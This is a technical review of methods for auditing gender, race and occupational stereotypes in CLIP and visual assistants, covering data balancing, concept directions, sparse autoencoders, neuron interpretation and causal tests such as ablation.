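Only an experiment that changes the data can show that the data causes the bias. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained over 150 models on original and balanced versions of Google's web data. Their method gives each training example a weight q between 0 and 1, which sets its chance of being kept. With s = 1 if the example shows or mentions a given gender, π the desired share of that gender, and y = 1 if it shows or mentions a given occupation, the weights must satisfy two conditions:

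average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

The first condition requires the gender's overall share to match the target, and the second requires the same within each occupation. Meeting both meant removing about 10% of the examples.

For one test, the researchers showed a SigLIP model a man and a woman and asked which was, for instance, the nurse. The score is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest difference:

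| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing the training data reduced the largest gap by 12% to 28%. This is direct evidence that the data contributes to the bias, but its full contribution could be larger, because the method removes only the correlations it targets. A model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and other pictures pair machinery with men. Balancing such related concepts as well further reduced the models' general preference for "man" over "woman" on unrelated pictures, but it weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the method could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

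The general preference for one gender also depended on when in training the balanced data came. Using it for only the last 10% of training was enough to reduce that preference. The links between gender and occupation depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether it came first or last, so a short correction at the end reduced them much less.

Balancing had no significant effect on how well the models recognised gender. It improved object classification but made image search worse, partly because it removed many pictures of people. In the SigLIP model, whose training data the researchers had also filtered for quality, object classification and image search both improved slightly.

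### What only a data audit can locate

An output test can show that a generator draws engineers as men, and an internal test might find which part of the network is responsible, but only a data audit can identify the captions the model learned this from or show that a curator's threshold let them in. A data audit can also separate two causes that may look the same in a model's behaviour. A group may appear too rarely in the data, or often but in a narrow range of contexts. The first problem calls for more pictures of the group, and the second for different pictures or captions.

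To show that a suspect set of captions caused a bias, researchers would still have to change the captions and retrain the model, which is expensive at this scale. They also need the training data, and even Stable Diffusion's is only partly public. Its training images are available, but it interprets prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not released. Seshadri and colleagues could not determine how much of the bias came from that encoder.

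## How are readable concepts extracted from inside a model?

The text "a photo of a doctor" mentions no gender, but its CLIP embedding may still encode one. *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) embedded three versions of a prompt for each of 100 professions, such as "a photo of a female doctor", "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a doctor". It then plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. The male and female versions formed separate clusters, and the versions without a gender overlapped with the male ones. The embedding of "a photo of a doctor" therefore seems to partly encode "male".

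Concepts are hard to find in a CLIP embedding because its several hundred numbers have no labels, and a concept usually spreads over many of them. Researchers use four main methods: concept directions, sums of word vectors, attention heads named with text, and sparse autoencoders. A toy example with invented numbers can illustrate all four. Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, medicine and maleness, and "a photo of a doctor" is (0.96, 0.28). Its male part is (0, 0.28). In a real model, the auditor has to find the directions that stand for medicine and maleness.

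### Concept directions

A concept direction is a direction in a model's vector space that represents a concept. The easiest way to get one for "male" is to embed the phrases "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", subtract the woman vector from the man vector, and scale the result to length 1. An auditor with labelled photographs can do the same with the average image embeddings of men and women. The auditor can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, and use its weights as the direction.

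Given a direction d, the male part of an embedding z is

male part = (z · d) d

The number z · d measures how far the embedding extends in that direction. For the toy doctor, z · d is 0.28 when d is (0, 1). Calculating it takes almost no computing power, but this method covers only the concepts the auditor thought to look for.

A direction can also capture more than the concept it is named after. Zhou and Gerych (2026) point out in *ConceptBasis* that differences between group averages include anything that tends to occur with the concept. Suppose 70% of the men in the labelled photographs wear medical clothing, compared with 30% of the women. The difference between the averages might then be (0.4, 1), which scales to (0.37, 0.93). Along this direction, the toy doctor scores 0.62 instead of 0.28, because medical content now raises the score for maleness.

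Zhou and Gerych's remedy is to estimate all the directions together. They fit each picture's embedding as a sum:

embedding ≈ constant + y₁b₁ + y₂b₂ + … + y_K b_K

Here y is 1 if the picture shows a concept and 0 if it does not, and b is the change in the embedding associated with that concept when the other concepts stay the same. In the toy example, this would separate maleness from medical clothing. The researchers tested the method with 256 concepts on photographs of objects, using SigLIP 2 embeddings passed through a small trained network. The typical absolute cosine between two directions, which measures their overlap, was 0.171 with group averages and 0.111 with the joint fit. It fell to 0.057 when they also trained the small network to push the directions apart, but this training changes the embeddings rather than only reading them.

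The joint fit needs a label for every concept on every picture, so Zhou and Gerych had a language model do the labelling. The fit also corrects only for concepts on the list. Overlap between concepts can help with predicting whether a picture shows a concept, because co-occurring cues are useful evidence. When Zhou and Gerych used the directions this way, group averages ranked a picture with the concept above one without it 90.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for their full method. The simple direction is therefore better suited to detecting men, but measuring how much of "doctor" is male requires the joint fit.

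### Sums of word vectors

SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not require the auditor to choose a concept. It describes a CLIP embedding with a short list of words and a weight for each:

1. Take a vocabulary of about 10,000 common words from image captions and embed each one with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Subtract the average picture embedding from the picture and the average word embedding from the words. This is necessary because CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of its space.
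3. Find the weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

|z − (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)|² + λ(w₁ + w₂ + …)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the embedding z from the word vectors c. The second term penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. A higher λ gives a shorter list of words. The method needs no training, only a small optimisation for each picture. At one setting in Zhou and Gerych's tests, it used an average of 13.5 words per picture.

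For the text "a photo of a doctor", the result would be of little use. The word "doctor" alone reconstructs the vector almost perfectly, so "man" gets a weight of zero, and the male part stays hidden inside the vector for "doctor". Removing "doctor" from the vocabulary may not help. Suppose the remaining words are "medicine" at (1, 0), "man" at (0, 1) and "surgeon" at (0.6, 0.8). Two sums reconstruct the toy doctor exactly:

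| Sum | Total weight | Weight of "man" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 × "medicine" + 0.28 × "man" | 1.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 × "medicine" + 0.35 × "surgeon" | 1.10 | 0 |

The penalty favours the sum with the lower total weight, so "surgeon" replaces "man" even though the embedding is just as male as before.

Such substitutions are common in practice. Zhou and Gerych tested 174 concepts and found that SpLiCE gave the word for a concept a weight of zero in, on average, 92.7% of the pictures that showed it. For 41 of the concepts, the word never appeared. A picture of a tiger, for example, can get the word "tiger" and not "animal". The researchers were comparing SpLiCE with their own method, but the explanation for the missing words follows from SpLiCE's formula. If SpLiCE lists "man" for a picture of a doctor, that is evidence that the model's representation of the picture has a male component, but the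 absence of "man" is hardly any evidence against one.

### Attention heads named with text

Concept directions and SpLiCE need only the final embedding. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how CLIP's image encoder builds that embedding.

The encoder is a transformer, a network that processes its input in a series of layers. It cuts the picture into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus one for the picture as a whole. Each layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that move information between these vectors, followed by a block of simpler units called neurons. Both add their results to a running total, so the final image vector is a sum:

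image vector = sum of the contributions of all heads + contributions of all neuron blocks + starting value

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the neuron blocks' direct contributions with their averages over many pictures, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by only a few percentage points. Most of the direct contribution came from attention heads in the last few layers. To name these heads, the researchers developed a procedure called TextSpan:

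1. Run the encoder on thousands of pictures and record what one head adds to the image vector each time.
2. Embed a pool of about 3,500 short descriptions written by a language model.
3. Find the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's contributions.
4. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then repeat.

The result is an ordered list of descriptions for each head. For some heads, most descriptions concerned a single property, such as colour, shape, number or location. Other heads had no obvious theme.

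This method applies to the image encoder, so the doctor example has to be a photograph. Suppose a photograph of a male doctor scores 0.28 along the male direction. That score is also a sum over heads, so the auditor can split it, for instance into 0.20 from one head, 0.05 from another and 0.03 from the rest. If TextSpan's list for the first head begins with descriptions of men and women, that head probably carries most of the information about gender.

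The procedure requires no training, but the auditor needs the model's weights and a large set of pictures. The labels can only come from the pool of descriptions, so a head that responds to gender would get a misleading label if no description mentioned men or women. The sum also covers only direct contributions. If a head in an early layer detected gender and passed it to a later head, the sum would attribute the whole effect to the later head.

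### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn concepts without a predefined list. Girrbach and colleagues used them to find themes in descriptions of LAION's pictures, but researchers more often train them on a model's embeddings or activations.

The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns an embedding z into a long list of activations h, one for each feature and most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, turns the list back into an approximate embedding ẑ:

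h = ReLU(W_e (z − b))

ẑ = W_d h + b

W_e and W_d are tables of numbers that the network learns, and b is a learned vector that centres the data. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations. Training minimises

|z − ẑ|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second encourages sparsity. As in SpLiCE, the aim is to reconstruct each vector accurately from a few directions, but here the network learns the directions from data. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the largest activations. Pach, Karthik and colleagues allowed about 20 active features per vector in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

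Sparse autoencoders can hide a concept in the same way as SpLiCE. It takes fewer active features to describe a male doctor with one feature for "male doctor" than with separate features for "male" and "doctor". The Matryoshka variant, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, reduces this problem by reconstructing the vector several times, each time with a larger group of features:

reconstruction error = sum over group sizes m of |z − ẑ(first m features)|²

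The smallest group has to describe every vector on its own, which favours broad concepts such as "male". Later features can then cover narrower concepts.

The features come without names. For an autoencoder trained on pictures, researchers usually look at the images that activate a feature most. If the top 16 all show koalas, they call it a koala feature. Guimard and colleagues trained theirs on text, so they looked for gender features with prompts instead. A language model wrote 20 captions about men, 20 about women and 328 neutral ones on other subjects. For each feature, the researchers took its median activation on the captions about men and calculated two shares:

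- the share of neutral captions that activated the feature less
- the share of captions about women that activated it less

The feature's score for "male" is the smaller of the two. A feature for "person" would be more active on a caption about a man than on nearly all the neutral captions but only about half of the captions about women, so its score would be around 0.5. A feature for "male" would score close to 1. The male part of "a photo of a doctor" is the high-scoring feature's activation on that prompt multiplied by the feature's direction. If several features score high, their products are added together.

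Guimard and colleagues trained each autoencoder, which had 16,384 features, on 8.5 million captions. This took about an hour and a half on a single A100 graphics processor. They reconstructed each embedding with 256 features and again with 512. Both are far more than the 20 that Pach and colleagues used, and too many for a person to easily read the whole description of one prompt.

### Does each feature stand for one concept?

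Pach and colleagues devised a score for how similar the pictures that activate a feature are. For every pair of pictures n and m, they took the cosine s between the pictures' embeddings from DINOv2, a separate image encoder. They then averaged these cosines, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures activated the feature strongly:

score = sum of (aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ) / sum of (aₙ × aₘ)

Here, a is the feature's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people two sets of pictures and asked which was more focused on one concept. Across 1,000 such questions, people agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

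In the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, the best coordinate of the original vector scored 0.01, while the best feature of a Matryoshka autoencoder scored 0.82. About 90% of the autoencoder's features scored higher than the original coordinates. The autoencoder had no more features than the vector had coordinates, so the improvement does not come only from having more units.

With 64 times as many features, the best score reached 1.00, but a feature that responds to just two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1. The score also underrates features for social concepts, because a good "male" feature should respond to men in kitchens, offices and football stadiums, and those pictures look very different. Pach and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ImageNet, which mainly contains pictures of objects and animals, so their results are better evidence for features of that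 kind than for gender features.

Sparse reconstructions also lose information. With 20 active features, the reconstruction captured 66.8% of the variance in CLIP's vectors, and with 50 it captured 74.9%. The features could therefore miss an association that is present in the original vectors.

A feature might look tidy and still have no influence on what the model does. To test for this, Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to the image encoder of LLaVA, a visual assistant, and changed one feature at a time. They compared the effect with that of a concept direction calculated from group averages. A language model judged the answers:

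| Test | Sparse feature | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Added concept appears and the answer still fits the prompt | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Removed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Removed concept disappears and unrelated content remains | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The two methods changed the target concept about equally often, but the sparse features did less damage to everything else. This is good evidence that many features have specific effects on the model's output, though the full test failed about half the time. Pach and colleagues note that some features had no clear effect, and that a golden retriever feature could bring up any kind of dog.

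### Can features separate gender from profession?

An auditor of the doctor example needs features that keep "male" apart from "doctor". Guimard and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "a photo of a male doctor", combining 100 professions and 20 sentence patterns with two genders or seven race groups. The test had three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the profession, either from CLIP's embeddings or from the sparse features.
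2. Freeze this probe and record its 100 scores for each sentence, one per profession.
3. Train another probe to guess the person's gender or race from those scores alone.

If the scores reveal gender, the profession probe must be relying on information mixed up with gender. Every profession appeared equally often with each group, so the probe had nothing to gain from learning a stereotype. These are the accuracies for two versions of CLIP:

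| CLIP version and attribute | From profession scores, CLIP embedding | From profession scores, sparse features | Directly from sparse features | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, gender | 92.3% | 80.0% | 99.7% | 50% |
| ViT-L/14, gender | 85.2% | 74.8% | 99.6% | 50% |
| ViT-B/16, race | 95.7% | 75.5% | 100% | 14.3% |
| ViT-L/14, race | 94.9% | 71.0% | 99.8% | 14.3% |

The autoencoder did not achieve this by losing information, because gender and race remained almost perfectly readable from the features as a whole, and the profession probe was still over 99% accurate. To summarise the results, Guimard and colleagues calculated a separation score:

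separation = 1 − (accuracy from profession scores − chance) / (direct accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means the profession scores contain no information about the group. In the smaller model, ViT-B/16, separation rose from 0.15 to 0.40 for gender and from 0.05 to 0.29 for race.

The features separate gender from profession better than the original embedding does, but far from completely. Some of the improvement could come from the number of features alone, because a probe with 16,384 numbers to choose from instead of several hundred may find it easier to avoid those that carry gender. A comparison with an equally wide set of random features would have tested this. The sentences also state the person's gender, whereas a stereotype concerns what "doctor" implies when the text does not mention gender. Guimard and colleagues then tested the features' value more directly by using them to reduce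 bias in CLIP.

### Do the features belong to the model or to the training run?

If two autoencoders trained on the same model find different features, some of those features may be accidents of training. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders, each with 4,096 features, on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. When they paired the features of different runs as closely as possible, the average similarity between paired directions was only 0.16, where 1 means identical.

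However, 512 of the features accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and among these the similarity was 0.92. The instability therefore came almost entirely from features that the autoencoders rarely used. Gender is common in pictures of people, so a "male" feature is probably among the stable ones, although the study did not check this. The problem is more serious for rare associations, such as one that affects only women of a particular group in a particular job. An auditor who finds a feature for a rare association should check that it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained.

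Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that nearly all the features responded either to pictures or to texts, but not both. In the doctor example, a "male" feature found with captions may therefore be inactive for photographs of men. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, attribute part of this split to the autoencoders. They added a small reward during training for using the same features on a picture and its caption. On artificial data containing concepts shared by pictures and texts, this raised the accuracy of identifying when each concept was active from 29% to 52%. The reward made no difference when the shared concepts did not match exactly, so it does not seem to create false shared features. For six real models, including CLIP, reconstruction was nearly as good with the reward as without it. This kind of autoencoder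 is therefore a better choice for an auditor who wants one "male" feature for both pictures and text.

### Are the features useful?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse features in language models to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that did not appear in the training examples. Linear probes on the model's ordinary activations worked better than probes on a few sparse features, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to break models down completely into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

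DeepMind's result is a strong argument against using sparse autoencoders to detect a concept that the auditor can already name and label. Guimard and colleagues' figures support this, since a probe could predict gender from CLIP's original embeddings with 100% accuracy and sparse features could not improve on that. DeepMind's result is less relevant to finding associations that nobody has listed, because a probe needs labels and an autoencoder does not. It also has little bearing on editing, where Pach and colleagues found that sparse features caused less collateral damage than concept directions did.

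### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this was mostly a misreading. A famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detected a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

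Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, though the exact share depends on what counts as one job.

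Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, supported part of this case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron was active for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. A stereotype might also be spread across many neurons, even if each one is readable.

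The evidence is less clear on how many neurons an auditor would have to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons mix concepts. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same limit on error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

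Using readable neurons would avoid the need to train an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

The main results in this debate come from language models and an image classifier, so they do not show that CLIP's neurons are readable. They are consistent with Pach and colleagues' low scores for CLIP, which were for coordinates of the running total, not for the neurons inside each layer. Neurons may also be less convenient for auditing CLIP's image encoder, because Gandelsman and colleagues found that attention heads, not neuron blocks, make most of the direct contribution to the image vector. A "male" neuron would therefore probably affect the label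 "doctor" mainly through heads in later layers, and an auditor would have to trace that route as well as read the neuron.

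## Does looking inside reveal associations that output tests miss?

The main hope for internal audits is that they will reveal stereotypes nobody thought to test for. To show that an audit has done this, the auditor has to find an association inside the model that was not on their list of associations to test, then show in a later test that it affects the model's outputs.

### Neurons for religions, regions and emotions

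Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied single neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder, mainly in a version that uses a convolutional network instead of a transformer. For each neuron, they examined the photographs that activated it most, artificial images optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it when shown as pictures of text. They could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons.

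One neuron responded to the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". An immigration neuron responded to Latin America. In its announcement of the research, OpenAI also described a neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

A single neuron can be misleading, so Goh and colleagues also compared words using the activations of the whole layer, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that did not contain "terror". This is good evidence that the association exists inside CLIP, but the test used written words, not pictures of people. Later output tests by Janghorbani and de Melo and by Hamidieh and colleagues found similar associations in CLIP models. The stereotype was already well known, so an auditor could have thought to test for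 it without the neuron. "Gorilla" was also one of the labels in Radford and colleagues' original output test.

The results for emotions were less predictable. The researchers took sentences such as "I feel confident" and calculated which image neurons would contribute most to a match. "Confident" drew on a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" on one for Asian culture. Few auditors would have listed the first association. As a check, the researchers artificially raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word rose. However, the top neuron was not necessarily the one for overweight people or Asian culture, so the check may not have covered these two associations. The researchers also did not test whether CLIP calls photographs of overweight people "confident" more often.

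Inspecting neurons can also miss associations that a model has learned. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but found no San Francisco neuron. Failing to find a neuron for a stereotype is therefore weak evidence that the model has not learned it.

### Skewed data or a skewed model?

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) used their method to summarise the "man" and "woman" classes of CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs. They combined the word lists for all the pictures in each class, using a vocabulary of 15,000 words and two-word phrases. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for women. The only clothing concepts in the top 50 for men were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel".

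The researchers then looked at the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. This discovery about people was partly open-ended, because the researchers chose to compare men with women but did not choose the words. However, it was a discovery about the dataset, since CLIP described the pictures correctly and the researchers did not test whether it links women with swimwear when the picture shows none.

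Another of their results is more informative about the model. For photographs of people in kimonos, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. They do not report a simple output test, such as offering CLIP the labels "person" and "doll" for photographs of people in kimonos and in other formal clothes.

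Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, searched for skewed content across whole datasets in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors inside CLIP's image encoder and kept 3,103 of its 32,768 features, discarding those that were too weak or too often active to interpret.
2. For each class of picture, they hid the area where a feature was active and measured how much CLIP's similarity to the class name fell. They also measured the similarity when only that area was visible. Features with little effect on recognising the class counted as context.
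3. They flagged context features that were unusually strong in the pictures of that class.

The method flagged an average of 2.45 concepts per class. Most of the highlighted examples concern objects and places, such as the association of necklaces with mannequins and of New York City with ice rinks. In one example about people, pictures of bridegrooms often had East Asian cultural contexts.

Choi and Lim also ran an output test. They divided ImageNet's test pictures by how strongly they showed the class and the flagged context, then measured the accuracy of 34 image classifiers. Accuracy was highest when both were strong and lower when the context was weak, even if the picture showed the class clearly. This suggests that flagged contexts affect accuracy in general. Because the result combines all the classes, it does not show that classifiers do worse on bridegrooms in other settings, let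 alone that they have learned a stereotype about bridegrooms.

### When a model's answer hides its internal associations

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) is the most direct test of whether outputs hide an association. It covers four open visual assistants with seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5. An image generator produced pictures of people in 15 occupations with their faces missing or obscured, and a human annotator removed any that showed the person's gender, leaving about 60 per occupation.

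When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the assistants almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, usually calling the person male. The researchers then asked each assistant to guess "male" or "female" in one word. These are the percentages of "male" answers for some of the occupations:

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
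|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

To compare these answers with the models' internal activations, the researchers used a score called LALS (Latent Association Leaning Score). In an assistant, the vectors for a picture's patches pass through the language model's layers along with the text. At each layer, the researchers converted each patch's vector into the model's space for text and found the 20 closest words from a list of male and female terms:

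patch score = (female words − male words) / 20

If 14 of the closest words are female and 6 are male, the score is 0.4. A picture's overall score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

For jobs such as firefighter, the score leaned male in every layer. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female throughout, though less strongly near the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones, and the most common answer was "male". No occupation showed the opposite pattern. The gap between the internal score and the answer was larger for some jobs than others. Averaged over the four assistants, only 53% of the answers for preschool teachers were "male".

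The female signal in the middle layers holds up well under the controls:

- Shuffling the male and female labels on the words reduced the signal by 98%.
- Ten pictures without people had scores close to zero.
- A classifier trained on pictures with visible gender gave results that correlated with the score on the ambiguous pictures, at 0.52.
- The scores for real photographs followed a similar path through the layers of Qwen2-VL. The correlation was 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, but there were only ten photographs of each, and the result for nurses was not statistically significant.

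The researchers also tested whether the signal affects the answer. In layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they removed the part of each patch's vector that lay along a gender direction. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, while firefighters stayed at 0%. With only 20 pictures per occupation, these figures are imprecise. In a second experiment, they added a female direction to the middle layers for three occupations with a gap. This raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL and to about 97% in LLaVA. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the change.

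There is less evidence for the claim in the paper's title that the last layers suppress the signal. The score depends on the conversion into text space, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues have not tested how much that conversion affects the pattern across layers. These assistants also compute their answer at the end of the text, using information that attention heads copied from the patches in earlier layers. The patches' vectors after the final layer play no part in the answer, so the signal could disappear from them after the model has used it. Adding the female direction in late layers did not change the answers, which fits this explanation, but the vectors there are several times longer, so the same addition changed them relatively little.

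Another possible explanation is that the assistants guess "male" unless the female signal is strong enough. This would explain the difference between florists and makeup artists, but not why Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 37% of the pilots and only 12% of the hairdressers, when the researchers' score leaned female for hairdressers and not for pilots. Either something else influences the answer, or the score doesn't capture everything the model encodes about gender.

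Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not create the pattern, since a version of Qwen2-VL without it showed a milder form of the same late fall. The fall was specific to pictures. When the model received only the name of a mostly female occupation, the female signal grew towards the end.

The study meets the second condition for a discovery and, for at least two of the assistants, the third. It does not meet the first, because the researchers chose gender and occupation in advance. It does show that a neutral description, or even a "male" answer, is not evidence that the model doesn't associate a job with women. This could matter when another system, such as an image search, reuses the model's embeddings. In a preliminary test, 70–80% of the reference pictures closest to florists and preschool teachers showed women. But the reference pictures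 of women were indoors and those of men outdoors, so similar scenes may explain the result.

### Could an output test have found the same associations?

None of these studies clearly meets all three conditions for an association about people. The links between kimonos and dolls and between confidence and being overweight come closest, but both still need an output test. OpenBias has an advantage here because any bias it correctly detects in generated pictures already affects the output.

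Internal methods can search more widely than a list such as So-B-IT. But SpLiCE needs only CLIP's final embedding, so a black-box auditor could test the same 15,000 terms. Choi and Lim's method uses internal vectors, but its main findings are about the contents of datasets, as are the themes Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION-400M.

Even the hidden association in the visual assistants was partly visible in their output. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to explain its guess about one florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then answered "male". A black-box auditor could have found this by asking for reasons. The internal measurements added evidence that the association was present across many pictures and influenced the answers.

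Examining models' internals has suggested associations worth testing, but it has not yet revealed an unexpected stereotype about people that output tests then confirmed.

### Who names the features?

The person or model that names a neuron or feature may share the stereotype that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose a feature responds to people in scrubs, and the pictures that activate it most all show women. A labeller might call it "nurse" even though nothing in the pictures separates nurses from doctors, which would add a stereotype to the audit. If the labeller called it "medical worker" instead, readers could miss that the feature might respond only to women.

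Choi and Lim asked GPT-4o to name each feature in two or three words from the five pictures that activated it most, with the irrelevant areas blacked out. Naming all 3,103 features cost about $7. To check the names, they gave the same task to another visual assistant, LLaVA-NeXT, and compared the two sets. The average cosine similarity was 0.75 in CLIP's text space and 0.86 in one of OpenAI's. In the OpenAI space, even "textured" and "knitted fringe" scored 0.81, so a high score does not mean that two names describe the same thing. And if both assistants have learned the same stereotype, they will agree on a wrong name.

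The names do not affect which features Choi and Lim's method flags, but CLIP's own associations could. If hiding a nurse's feminine features lowers the picture's similarity to the word "nurse", the method may treat those features as essential to being a nurse and not flag them as a bias. Choi and Lim found that largely the same features were essential under three versions of CLIP. This suggests that differences between the versions have little effect on the results, but it doesn't rule out a stereotype that all three share.

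The pictures that activate a feature most can also mislead an auditor about what it responds to. Goh and colleagues had a person sort more than 400 pictures that activated an Africa neuron to varying degrees. The person didn't know how strongly each picture activated it. The strongest activations came from pictures of things like flags and country names. Medium activations were much more common and came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. An auditor who looked only at the strongest examples could name the neuron after a place and miss its response to ethnicity.

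Each SpLiCE feature is already a word, so it doesn't need to be named afterwards, but the word may not match the concept. In Zhou and Gerych's test on photographs of objects, SpLiCE's weight for a word was higher for a picture that showed the concept than for one without it only 53.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. Bhalla and colleagues also removed sexually explicit and other unsafe captions before collecting SpLiCE's vocabulary, so the method may have no suitable word for a sexualised association with women.

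Marin-Llobet and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their male and female words in advance, but this limited them to finding what those words could measure. An auditor who wants to search without a preset list can treat each feature's name as a prediction to test. If a feature really means "nurse", it should respond equally to male and female nurses in otherwise identical pictures, and much less to doctors of either sex.

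## Can a stereotyped association be traced to particular parts of a model?

Finding a readable "female" feature inside CLIP does not show that the feature causes the model to label female doctors as nurses. Researchers test for causation mainly with ablation and activation replacement.

### Ablation, activation replacement and random controls

Ablation removes what one part of a model contributes. In mean ablation, the auditor replaces an attention head's contribution to each picture's image vector with its average contribution over all pictures, so that the contribution no longer depends on who is in the picture. If the model then labels fewer female doctors as nurses, the head was helping to cause the error.

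Activation replacement, also called activation patching, replaces activations with those from another input instead of an average. The auditor runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as questions about "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", then inserts one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the answer moves towards that of the first run, the layer carries information about the difference, and later layers use that information.

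Damaging a model can look like correcting it, because the gap between its results for men and women may shrink when it gets worse at recognising everyone. The auditor therefore needs to apply the same treatment to randomly chosen parts of the model as a control.

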